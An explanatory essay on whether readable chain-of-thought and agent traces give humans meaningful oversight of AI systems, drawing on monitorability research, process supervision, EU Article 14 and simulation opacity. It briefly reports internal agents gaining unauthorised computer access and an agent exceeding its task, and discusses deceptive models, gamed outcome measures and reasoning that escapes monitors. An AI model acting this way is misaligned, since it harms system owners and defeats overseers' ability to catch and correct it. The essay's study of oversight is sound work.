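# Does Being Able to Read Every Step of an AI System Give Humans Meaningful Oversight?

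## What it means to read the steps and to oversee the system

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch what an AI system does, judge it, correct it and take responsibility for the outcome. With most machine-learning systems, an overseer can see the inputs and outputs but little in between, because the calculation consists of millions or billions of arithmetical operations that mean nothing to a reader. Systems built on language models, however, do much of their work in writing. They reason in ordinary language, send messages from one model to another and issue commands to other software. A person can read the record of a run line by line. Researchers disagree about how much that helps, since the record may be very long and its lines depend on one another in ways that no single line shows.

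The disagreement matters in practice because such systems already act on computers outside their developers' control. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes how internal agents at the AI company OpenAI carried out a multiday operation to gain unauthorised access to computers belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

### How a model's work becomes a readable record

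A language model is a program that takes text and calculates which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next. The computer adds one token, then repeats the calculation on the longer text. A chain of thought is the text a model writes this way while working towards an answer or an action. Tekofsky (2025), in *What's your AI thinking?*, compares it to a scratch pad on which the model passes notes to itself.

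A model uses its written notes to work out its answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, trace this to the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models. For each token, the calculation runs through a stack of layers from first to last. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it out as a token and then reads that token back in. A sufficiently long series of calculations, each depending on the one before, must therefore pass through the text at some point, and the text serves as working memory. A model could in principle give the words private meanings that nobody can decode, but Korbak and colleagues argue that models tend to use language much as people do because they learn from human writing.

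Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. During reinforcement learning, where the model improves by trial and reward, developers mostly reward the final answer rather than the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues see an opportunity for safety because the reasoning may contain things, such as an intent to misbehave, that training would penalise in an answer. They also warn that the chain of thought is an incomplete record. Its faithfulness, meaning how closely it reflects the computation that produced the output, is a separate empirical question.

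A language model on its own only produces text. An ordinary program called a scaffold turns it into an agent, which acts repeatedly through tools to complete a task. The scaffold sends the model the task and the record so far. If the reply contains a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format to do something such as search a database or run code, the scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the scaffold reaches a limit. A scaffold can also store notes for later use and pass text between several models, so that a group of agents shares one job. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's research body for AI safety, lists web browsing, writing and running code, and collaboration with other agents among the capabilities of current systems.

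A step is one unit of the system's work that somebody can inspect separately, such as a sentence of reasoning, a message or a tool call. A step is readable if a competent person can understand and judge it on its own. The trace is the full record of a run, including the results that tools return. In the invented trace below, a small museum uses two agents to look after its photo server.

| Step | Kind | Content |
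|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasoning, first agent | The server is 94 per cent full. Exact duplicates are the safest files to delete. |
| 2 | Tool call, first agent | List every photograph that appears in more than one folder. |
| 3 | Result | 8,214 photographs appear in both the archive folder and the catalogue folder. |
| 4 | Tool call, first agent | Delete the archive copies. Keep the catalogue copies, which staff use every day. |
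| 5 | Reasoning, second agent | The catalogue loads slowly. The museum's instructions permit smaller images there, because the archive holds full-size copies. |
| 6 | Tool call, second agent | Replace every photograph in the catalogue with a smaller version. |

The museum ends up with no full-size copy of 8,214 photographs, yet a reader who took the entries one at a time might well have approved them all. Deleting a duplicate loses nothing while the other copy exists, and the museum's own instructions allow the smaller images. The second agent's reasoning does contain a falsehood, since the archive no longer holds the full-size copies, but a reader could catch it only by comparing that entry with the earlier deletion. The damage belongs to the composite, meaning the whole that the steps make up, including how they depend on one another and what they bring about together.

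The comparison is quick with six steps, but real traces are often far longer, and the reader is frequently another program. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes it as common to use a language model as a monitor that reviews an agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both. People may then look only at what the monitor flags.

### The claim and the standard

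Delaney, Guest and Araujo argue in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models need to work in steps to solve complex problems, so people can monitor the steps and intervene when a chain of thought expresses a concerning intention. The general claim under test is that people can oversee a system if a competent person can read and judge each of its steps. This claim moves from a property of the individual steps to an ability that concerns the whole system. The museum's trace contains no concerning intention, so a reader looking for one would have found no reason to intervene.

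People have meaningful oversight of a system when they can notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to judge it, step in while it matters, and answer for the outcome. Someone may have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a curator who opens a blurred photograph a month later notices the problem too late to step in. A technician who has a stop button but no idea what the agents are doing can step in at any time, but has no basis for deciding when.

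Other writers divide the field differently. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* sorts oversight by time, into audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, separate oversight from control. They define control as preventing failures before or during operation. Oversight, for them, is either policy and governance or work done after the fact, and it often involves detection and remedy. They would class much of what the four-part standard calls stepping in as control. The difference is partly one of terminology, since they hold that any oversight meant to prevent harm requires control.

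Manheim and Homewood argue that an overseer generally needs to know the system's inputs and outputs, its design and components, how its subsystems interact, and how it responds to different kinds of change. Reading steps one by one provides some of this knowledge but doesn't show the interactions. They also distinguish between missing a failure through human fallibility, which a second reviewer may catch, and missing it because reviewers lack the understanding that type of failure requires, which further review does not fix. They treat accountability as an additional requirement that oversight can support but does not guarantee, which is a good reason to list answering for the outcome as a separate ability.

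The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation for anomalies and unexpected performance. They must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and be able to interpret that output correctly. They must also be free to disregard or reverse the output, and able to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. All of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so people can disagree about what the article requires in a given case.

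These provisions correspond quite closely to noticing, understanding and stepping in. The overseer has to understand the system, including its capacities and limitations, and Article 14 nowhere treats a readable record of steps as sufficient for that. The article has less on answering for the outcome. The closest provision is a rule for remote biometric identification. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must each verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

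Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The obligations for many high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that the EU postponed them nine days before that date by publishing an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028.

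A philosophical account helps where Article 14 gives little detail. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, found that it lacked a detailed theory. They start from the familiar worry that a person may be "in the loop" yet control very little, for instance if the job is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

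The condition they call tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy the system, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts had been different, the behaviour would have to have changed to suit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show that a system can give good results without meeting this condition, using the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

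Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. This person need not be watching when the system acts. They could be a designer, or a commander who decided to deploy it long before. But the same person must meet both conditions. Suppose that a weapon's programmers know its limits but consider its use to be the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Nobody then meets both conditions, and the result is a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. A system of readable steps risks a similar gap, because every step may have a competent reader while nobody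 both understands the whole system and will answer for it.

### Two pricing rules and a book about flies

A real case from 2011 is small enough to work through completely. Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, described it in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. *The Genetics of Book Price Design* (Gregory, 2011) dates his account to 22 April of that year. Eisen writes that a researcher in the Berkeley laboratory wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's out-of-print book on developmental biology. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

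Eisen checked the two new copies daily and worked out the sellers' rules from the prices alone. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Both rules had a plausible commercial purpose. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen suspected that bordeebook had no copy, relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and needed a margin to buy the book elsewhere if somebody ordered it.

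Let *P* be bordeebook's price at the start of a round. Profnath sets its price at 0.9983*P*, and bordeebook then sets its own at 1.270589 × 0.9983*P*, or about 1.268*P*. Each round therefore raises the price by almost 27 per cent, and after *n* rounds it is about *P* × 1.268ⁿ. A book that starts at 100 dollars costs about 1,080 dollars after ten rounds and about 11,600 after twenty. It passes one million dollars in the thirty-ninth round and 23 million in the fifty-second. The formula fits the record well. Early on, Eisen saw bordeebook's copy at $3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds at the two published factors give a price within fifty dollars of the $23,698,655.93 peak on 18 April.

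Each rule is a single multiplication, about as readable as a step can be. If the two factors multiply to more than 1, the prices climb without end, and if they multiply to less than 1, the prices fall. Neither rule alone determines which will happen, and neither program had a ceiling or any other check for absurd results. It seems that nobody at either firm had considered the two rules together, though anyone who did would have seen the outcome with a pocket calculator. The case is therefore good evidence that people can read every part and still miss what the parts do together, but it is no evidence that the joint effect was beyond human understanding. Eisen did remark that a third or fourth seller might have made the pattern harder to work out.

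The sellers did poorly on the first of the four abilities, noticing the problem. If the price began near 100 dollars and rose once a day, it had been climbing for about six weeks before the laboratory came across it, and the first people known to have noticed were would-be customers. Once someone looked, the problem was easy to understand and to stop. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, which ended the climb, although only one of the two sellers seems to have changed anything. It is less clear whether either firm could answer for the outcome, since each could defend its own rule and neither had chosen the combination. The tracking condition had failed much earlier, because profnath undercut its rival to sell a book, but its program kept raising the price long after any buyer would have paid it.

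### Three positions

One view is that a person who can follow each step and how the steps connect can, with enough time and suitable tools, follow the whole. A second view is that the whole can stay opaque even when every step is clear. This opacity may be contingent, meaning that more time or better tools would remove it, or essential, meaning that beings like us cannot overcome it. A third view is that oversight does not require understanding the whole, because people can notice failures, judge them, step in and answer for the results without it.

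## The case that readable steps make the whole system readable

Optimists about readable steps claim that when a system keeps its goals and reasoning in text, people can understand it through that text even if they can't read its neural network, much as they understand one another without examining neurons. The main arguments date from 2022 and 2023, when an agent was usually a general-purpose language model inside a hand-written program.

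### Explaining an agent as one explains a person

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) apply this idea to the danger that people lose control of highly capable AI. A language agent, in their sense, combines a language model with files of sentences that serve as its beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The program around the model gives each sentence its role. For example, a sentence works as a goal because the program gives it to the model whenever the agent has to plan.

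Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023, with agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each agent starts with a written backstory covering its occupation, relationships and goals. The program records the agent's observations as sentences in a "memory stream". The stream soon becomes unwieldy, so the program uses the model to score memories for importance and to pick out those relevant to the current situation. In a step called reflection, the model draws general conclusions from the memories, for example about the agent's values, and the program stores these too. The model then writes a plan for the day, which joins the stream and can change as events unfold. One agent, Sam Moore, began a day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it canvassing, and by the evening the whole town was discussing Sam's chances.

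Anyone who wants to know why Moore approached a neighbour can look up the goal, the memories and the plan. These explain the action in the way we ordinarily explain what people do, by what they want and what they think will achieve it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this kind of explanation, called belief-desire psychology, works for language agents because the program makes the stored sentences function as beliefs and desires. Their argument doesn't require that the agents really have beliefs, only that they behave as though they do.

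In the argument about interpretability, a system is interpretable to the extent that people can understand how it produces its outputs. Neural networks are hard to interpret because their parameters don't correspond one-to-one with features of the world. A single artificial neuron may carry information about both dogs and cars. Human brains are also fairly hard to interpret at the level of neurons, yet investigators uncover hiring discrimination and police misuse of force by asking people to explain what they did and why. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call the level of reasons personal and the level of neurons subpersonal. An agent's files show the personal level. They concede that language agents may bring little progress in understanding the underlying network, but hold that people can explain an agent's behaviour without that understanding.

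If AI agents write their plans in text, people can find and disable an agent that plans to seize power, and less capable AI systems could do much of the checking. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give this a lot of weight. In one illustration, they take an existing estimate of 0.4 for the probability that power-seeking AI, once it exists, would permanently disempower humanity, and reduce it to 0.04. A more modest version reduces it to 0.2. They assumed both reductions to show how the argument would work and did not base either on a measurement.

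The comparison with people is persuasive up to a point, but a person's stated reasons can also be rationalisations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest checking whether the pros and cons GPT-4 lists for a plan match the ways the plan would change if circumstances were different. They predict a reliable match but report no test. A reader of the forum version of their work raised a related doubt about how much of anyone's real beliefs and desires text can capture. People plan with everything their brains encode, including much that they have never put into words. A language model's weights also hold much knowledge that isn't in any memory file.

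### Legible parts and the dispute over how developers would build

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a July 2023 forum post, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called language model agents "an unusually safe way to build powerful AI systems". He meant systems whose parts solve tasks that people understand and exchange results in forms that people understand. He thought that, for a given level of overall ability, a system is safer the more its developers rely on this arrangement rather than on larger models.

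Christiano gave several reasons. An agent of this kind takes steps that a person who understood the goal would rate highly, so every step depends on the model's estimate of human judgement. Developers don't have to turn the goal into a measurable score, which a system might learn to satisfy without doing what they wanted. Good organisation also lets a weaker model do the job, and he linked the risk of a deceptive model to the complexity of whatever developers optimise as a single unit. Splitting a complicated task into simpler parts also makes it easier to tell what the whole system is doing and why, and gives people more places to intervene.

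The last reason bears most directly on oversight, but he offered it as a natural presumption without much argument, and he described the post as an outline of a view, not a complete case. He excluded systems that developers optimise end to end, adjusting everything together for the final result. He also excluded systems in which single uses of a model are "just 'cogs in the Turing machine'", presumably because being able to read one of those uses reveals little about the whole system.

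Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments that few real systems fitted the description. He wrote that handing sub-problems to separate processes rarely beat good prompting at the time, and that AutoGPT, a well-known early agent, did not work. He expected the fastest route to capable agents to be end-to-end reinforcement learning in complicated environments, and thought the resulting agents would be hard to audit.

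Christiano answered by predicting that the gap between a model's instant answers and what it could do with a chain of thought and tools would keep widening, and that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to performance. He thought even models trained end to end would keep breaking tasks into pieces that at least looked comprehensible and using tools through human interfaces. He gave a 50 per cent chance that decomposition with hidden context, where each sub-process gets only part of the material, would obviously help about as much as chain of thought did.

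Habryka said it would be great if AI developed the way Christiano described. They disagreed mostly about what developers would build, so later events can partly settle the disagreement.

### Supervising the process

Ought, a research organisation that had earlier tried splitting up questions among teams of people, set out to build legible AI systems. In Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun contrast supervising outcomes, which means adjusting a system according to how well its results score, with supervising process, which means judging whether each part of the work is the right thing to do. For example, engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go by, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it.

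Ought argued that process supervision can guide work whose results arrive too late to learn from, such as forecasts over several decades, and that it leaves no outcome measure for a system to game. Ought also warned that parts that look separate may not have separate meanings. MuZero, a program that plays chess and Go, contains a network that predicts the next state of the game. This network looks like a model of the world, but MuZero's developers trained all its networks together to maximise reward, so the predicted states need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. The same could happen to a readable decomposition if developers trained its parts jointly on an overall score. Ought expected strong pressure to do this, because joint training can almost always improve the score.

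In a forum comment included in *All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies*, Stuhlmüller calls reasoning "authentic" if it meets three conditions. It must be legible, so that people can understand it. It must be complete, with nothing missing that mattered to the conclusion. It must also have caused the conclusion, which rules out a fluent justification for an answer the model had already reached in another way. Stuhlmüller adds a practical requirement that the results be at least as good as those of end-to-end systems.

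A readable step is not enough to meet these conditions, because a person reading a trace can judge whether it is legible but not whether it is complete or caused the answer. Ought's solution was to break a question into sub-questions and answer each in a separate model call that does not see the larger context. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) explains why this helps. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model sees the question throughout, so nobody can verify that it needed the written reasoning to reach its answer. If one call writes the reasoning and another has to answer from that text, with no other information that would let it solve the task directly, then the text must be part of what caused the answer.

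A system could use two model calls to answer whether a medical trial used a placebo. The first picks out a paragraph of the trial report, and the second answers from that paragraph alone. If the answer is wrong, a reader can see whether the first call picked the wrong paragraph or the second got the wrong answer from the right one. This check is less reliable if the model memorized the report during training, because it then has a source that doesn't appear in the trace.

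However, a call with limited context can't detect conflicts with work outside that context. The museum's second agent, for example, had no information about the first agent's deletion. Isolating the steps makes each one easier to check, but whoever designs or reads the composite still has to check how the steps interact.

### What developers found by reading the traces

Reppert and colleagues tested the approach on questions about scientific papers. Their workflow, iterated decomposition, begins with a very simple division of the task. The developer runs it on examples with known answers, finds the failures, and reads the inputs and outputs of each call to see which part went wrong. The developer improves that part, often by splitting it further, and repeats the process until performance is good enough or time or money runs out. For reading the calls, Ought built a viewer named ICE, which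 displays a run as an expandable tree and a sortable table and can handle hundreds or thousands of calls.

| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a trial used a placebo | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 25% | 65% |
| Identify the experiments in a paper | 40% | 70% |
| Identify the groups in each trial | 55% | 86% |
| Report how well participants kept to the treatment | 53% | 70% |
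| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

The work on placebos shows what a trace can reveal. The starting system misclassified 14 of 48 trials, all 14 of which had used a placebo. In ten cases, the call that selected a passage found no evidence of one. In the other four, it found a mention without a full description, and the next call wrongly concluded that there was no placebo. The developers then added two methods. One checked each paragraph for a placebo and combined the answers. The other identified the groups in the trial and asked whether any had received a placebo, as the developers did when they read papers themselves.

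Accuracy rose to 98 per cent, and the traces showed that almost all the improvement came from the paragraph method. Whenever the other method tentatively identified a placebo group, it also found that participants might have known which group they were in, so it returned an unclear verdict. The developers could therefore learn something from the traces about how the whole system worked that the final accuracy figure alone would not have revealed. However, a simple program that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" reached 94 per cent on the same question, though only 10 per cent on describing the placebo.

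The experiment by Reppert and colleagues is good evidence that readable steps help people understand and repair a known failure, but it doesn't show that a reader would have noticed the failure from the trace. The researchers always had the correct answer available, so they knew which runs had failed before they opened a trace. The supervisors had also designed the decomposition themselves, and the researchers describe such decompositions as fairly simple even when they involve hundreds of calls. The researchers compared their systems with simpler pipelines and not with a rival trained end to end, so Stuhlmüller's requirement of competitive results remains untested.

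Reppert and colleagues cite a finding from Press and colleagues (2022) that also counts against assuming too quickly that what is true of the parts is true of the whole. When a language model answered every sub-question correctly, it still got the full question wrong about 40 per cent of the time. Having the model write out its reasoning narrowed the gap.

### Words, meanings and a million calls

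All of these arguments depend on the words inside a system meaning what a human reader takes them to mean. Stephen Fowler questions this assumption in *Scaffolded LLMs*, a 2023 essay that accepts that natural language benefits safety. The mismatch in meaning that concerns Fowler can exist without deception or any pressure on the model to hide information. Researchers had found "glitch tokens", odd strings of text that made some GPT-3 models behave erratically, and models can also pick up hidden associations from malicious text in their training data. Ordinary language is ambiguous too. According to Dan Neidle, an AutoGPT agent told only to find people advertising tax avoidance schemes then tried to contact the British tax authority.

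Glitch tokens are rare, and they give little reason to think that a model misreads an ordinary sentence about photographs. Fowler is unsure how serious the problem would be in practice, but the essay does show that a reader can't assume that words match their function.

A commenter on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's work imagined an agent whose program stores the opposite of each task and reverses it again on retrieval. The memory file would contain "Do not write a poem", and the agent would write a poem. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that every architecture fixes the role of its stored text, though not always in the same way. They need a translation function, recoverable from the architecture, that takes each stored sentence to its real meaning. For the reversing agent, the function is to negate the sentence.

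This is a good answer to the constructed case, and it also deals with part of Fowler's worry, provided somebody can find the function. Another commenter worried that an agent might query a model a million times, through a network of prompts that takes shape only while the system runs, and so end up far removed from the psychology of any single call. People might then understand what each call does without understanding what the whole system does. The translation function was proposed in response to the reversed tasks, and it doesn't obviously help with this concern.

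Suppose each of the million calls produces one message, a perfect translation function is available, and a person needs ten seconds to read each message. Reading them all would take about 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work. The messages also form roughly 500 billion pairs. Most of these pairs will contain unrelated messages, but translating each message doesn't show which pairs matter. A translation function also wouldn't have saved the museum's photographs, because the entries were already in plain English.

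Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have a better reply in their own account. Belief-desire psychology is a way of coping with scale, because we can usually predict a colleague's behaviour from a few goals and plans without following every thought. A Smallville agent allows the same shortcut, since one memory stream feeds all its planning. If a system with a million calls also had a central plan and the calls reliably carried it out, an overseer could read the plan and skip most of the rest. But a network that forms during the run may have no such plan, and the museum's trace doesn't contain one.

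### Training on whole tasks

Developers now commonly train agents by reinforcement learning on whole tasks, as Habryka expected. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes training a language model as it acts, observes the result and acts again. The survey lists planning, tool use, memory maintenance and self-reflection among the abilities this training gives the model. In Smallville, a hand-written program organised memory, reflection and planning.

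Cost is one reason for the change. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes that labelling every intermediate action is expensive, which encourages developers to reward whole episodes that a program can check. Reppert and colleagues predicted in 2023 that without better infrastructure, training on outcomes would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise". Stuhlmüller had also conceded that developers would probably need reinforcement learning to be competitive.

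The agent in *T1* (2026) has 122 billion parameters, works through a command line and takes more than 300 turns of tool calls on some tasks. Its developers trained it purely on the outcomes of the commands it ran. A checking program tests those outcomes against a list of requirements, so the agent can earn partial credit, but the credit does not depend on whether a person would approve of its reasoning.

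This weakens one part of Christiano's argument. He relied on agents taking steps that people would rate highly, but training on outcomes favours whatever steps lead to a good result. He also expected end-to-end training to add little, which looks mistaken because *ECHO* (2026) reports that recent methods based on outcomes or checkable rewards improve agents in search, coding and in-depth research. But he was right that agents trained this way could keep using human interfaces, and a programmer can still read the commands that *T1*'s agent issues.

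Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered the worry that the underlying model might have goals of its own. They replied that nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, and that its weights do not change while the agent runs, so any long-term scheme would have to be stored in the agent's memory, where people could read it. The weights of a deployed agent may well stay fixed today too. But a model that has learned from thousands of attempts at acting as an agent has had ample opportunity to learn how its outputs lead to actions, even if nobody tells it.

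A forum commenter predicted this in 2023 and also found a gap in the argument about memory. A model does not have to store a plan if it would work out the same plan again in the same situation. The paper did, however, recommend language agents as an alternative to agents trained by reinforcement learning, and suggested such training only for narrow tasks. Today's agents are language agents trained by reinforcement learning, so the paper's case for language agents does not automatically apply to them.

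Training on outcomes also makes the translation function harder to find. When a programmer decides how an agent uses its notes, the rule is in the program and anyone can read it. When the model learns how to use its notes during training, part of the rule is in the weights. Another commenter pointed out that rewarding correct conclusions gives a model an incentive to pack more meaning into each word than people do. The architecture alone therefore no longer guarantees that an agent's notes keep their ordinary meaning, though none of this shows that the notes of current agents have lost it.

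Researchers are trying to restore some of what the older designs provided. An agent on a long task can't keep the whole record in context, so it works from a shortened version. *ECHO* observes that most training methods don't specify whether the information in this version can be traced back to the turn it came from, and proposes labelling it by source. With these labels, a reader of the museum's trace could check where the second agent got the idea that the archive still held full-size copies. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes model designs that put more of the reasoning into text, because developers might otherwise move to models that reason in internal activations, and comparatively little research is trying to prevent that.

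## The case that the whole stays opaque when every step is readable

Scientists encountered a version of this problem in computer simulations long before anyone built agents from language models. A simulation calculates the state of a system, such as the Earth's climate, one short interval at a time. People write the rules, and each calculation is arithmetic that a person could do on paper. Yet the researchers who run it often struggle to explain its result. Philosophers of science call this difficulty opacity, and disagree about what it consists of and whether anyone can remove it.

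Simulation is a useful comparison because an addition means the same thing everywhere in a program, while the words in an agent's notes may drift from their ordinary meaning. If a simulation can still be opaque as a whole, an agent could be too, even if its notes are honest and well worded.

### Too many steps to check

Much of the debate goes back to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose 2009 definitions Greif quotes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element that matters for knowledge of the process. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A new employee may come to understand an opaque program by studying it, but study cannot remove essential opacity. Humphreys thought most simulations are essentially opaque to people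 because the computations are too fast and too complex for any group of humans to reproduce or understand.

Greif also quotes an earlier passage, from 2004, according to which transparency would require that a person be able to divide the process into modular steps that are acceptable "both individually and in combination with the others". The entries in the museum's trace were acceptable individually but not in combination.

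The definition from 2009 leaves open which elements count as relevant. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, shows that the answer depends on how finely one divides the process. A scientist can know the model's states at successive dates, because they appear in the output, but nobody can know every individual addition in the computation, though it is doubtful that each one is relevant. With agents, too, a reader could count "free some space on the server" as one step, or count each sentence of reasoning behind it as a step. The claim that the steps are readable therefore means little until somebody specifies what counts as a step.

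Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, fill this gap by treating a computation as an argument. The starting assumptions are the premises, the result is the conclusion, and the relevant elements are the steps that justify it. A person may lack access to these steps because the machine produces and discards them too fast for anyone to see. Or the person may have access to every step but be unable to check them all, in which case the justification is not surveyable. Formally, they define a justification as surveyable if it is finite in length and somebody can check it in finite time. They add that humans have limited time, space and mental capacity.

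What counts as one step depends on the reader. Someone who knows how an adding circuit works may accept its result without examining its parts. Durán and Formanek argue that a person who knows the hardware well could justify every step of a tiny program that prints "hello world", so the program would not be opaque to that person. An agent's trace gives readers access to the steps it records, but a reader who could easily understand any single line may still be unable to survey a long trace as a whole.

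Surveyability comes from an argument about mathematics. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing it to calculations on 1,834 configurations, which they checked by computer, as John D. Cook recounts in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (2026). In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko described a surveyable proof as one that mathematicians can definitively check by hand, and objected that nobody could check this one that way in a reasonable time. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Appel and Haken had surveyed all the configurations by using a computer.

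Teller's reply supports the case for having another program read the traces. If surveying with an instrument counts as surveying, then people who use a reliable monitor to read a million messages have surveyed them. But such checking can leave out an explanation of why a result holds. A proof-checking program verified a formal version of the four-colour proof in 2005, and mathematicians accept the result, yet nobody has found a proof that shows a reader why four colours always suffice. Durán and Formanek argue that people can be justified in trusting processes they cannot survey, but this is different from understanding them.

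Agents with readable steps come closest to what Imbert (2017) calls global opacity. As Beisbart explains the term, a computation is globally opaque when people cannot know all of it, even though they may be able to understand any single part.

Transparent parts still let people search for a fault by halving. An investigator with a record of 1,000 steps checks the state of the system at the midpoint. If something is already wrong, the fault lies in the first half, and otherwise in the second. Ten such checks are enough to find the faulty step. However, this works only if the investigator can recognise a bad state on sight and the state stays bad once it goes wrong. At the museum, the first agent's deletion had not yet lost anything, so an investigator searching this way would judge it sound and blame only the second agent's command to shrink the catalogue.

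### How the combinations multiply

A trace of *n* steps contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of steps. The museum's six entries make 15 pairs, which a careful reader could consider in a few minutes. A trace of 1,000 steps has 499,500 pairs. Reading each step once for ten seconds takes less than three hours, but spending ten seconds on every pair would take almost 1,400 hours, or about 35 working weeks. Some failures require a combination of three steps, and 1,000 steps contain more than 166 million groups of three. These figures are upper limits, because a reader can dismiss nearly all the combinations at once if the record shows which files each command read or changed.

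The number of ways a program can behave grows faster still. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, argue that software-intensive science differs from older science because software is full of conditional instructions, which do one thing if a condition holds and another if it does not. Each independent two-way branch doubles the number of paths the program could take. A 1,000-line program with such a branch every ten lines has 100 branches and 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A computer that tested a billion paths per second would need around 40 trillion years to test them all. Symons and Horner conclude that the number of paths limits what standard methods of error correction can achieve.

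Someone who reads an agent's entire trace learns what it did on one occasion, but not what it would have done if a search had returned a different file or a command had failed. Many oversight decisions depend on how the agent would act in these other situations, since an organisation that lets an agent keep working after a clean review is relying on behaviour that nobody has seen.

### Checking every step without understanding the outcome

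Beisbart uses a thought experiment to argue that something would still be missing even if people could read long traces quickly. In it, a super-scientist named Susan knows all the relevant details about a simulation's computations and has checked every one, so she has fully surveyed the simulation.

Beisbart argues that Susan may still fail to grasp how the computations are connected. Suppose a variable *v* rises above 1 at some step. The reason may be that *v* was above 0.8 one step earlier and that two other variables were each above 0.1. Susan knows all these values, but she may not know that the earlier ones are the reason for the later one. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if a particular computation had gone wrong, because she has checked only the run that took place. She would have to calculate the altered run's values or anticipate them from a close knowledge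 of the model.

Susan can't check a calculation without looking at the numbers that went into it, so it seems right that she sees how neighbouring steps connect. It is less clear that she sees the connections across a long run, where an early value may influence a result through thousands of intermediate ones. Checking every step shows her that each calculation is correct, but not which early values affected the result. She also still can't work out what would happen if the run were changed.

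Beisbart's other example is John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of squares that are either live or dead. In each round, a live square with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and a dead square with exactly three becomes live. All other squares are dead in the next round. Anyone can check any square in any round by counting the live squares among its eight neighbours in the round before. Beisbart brings up the game because Alvarado and Humphreys had proposed in 2017 that a representation is opaque when its states or its rules of change are not open to human understanding. It is very hard to understand how the game's outcomes arise, even though its states and rules are completely open.

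Three live squares in a row flip between a horizontal and a vertical line forever. A row of four settles within two rounds into a ring of six squares that never changes. A row of five becomes, after six rounds, four separate lines of three that keep flipping. A row of six grows and breaks apart, and by the twelfth round every square is dead. Someone who had checked every square in the runs from three, four and five would have no obvious way to predict that a row of six dies out.

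This inability to move from one case to the next is central to Beisbart's account of opacity. He takes it from the philosopher Alison Hills's (2016) work on understanding why something is so. Hills lists six abilities of people who understand why an event happened. They can follow someone else's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can infer the event from the explanation, and give the right explanation when told of the event. They can also make both inferences for similar cases, saying what would have happened under slightly different conditions and what would have had to differ for a slightly different result.

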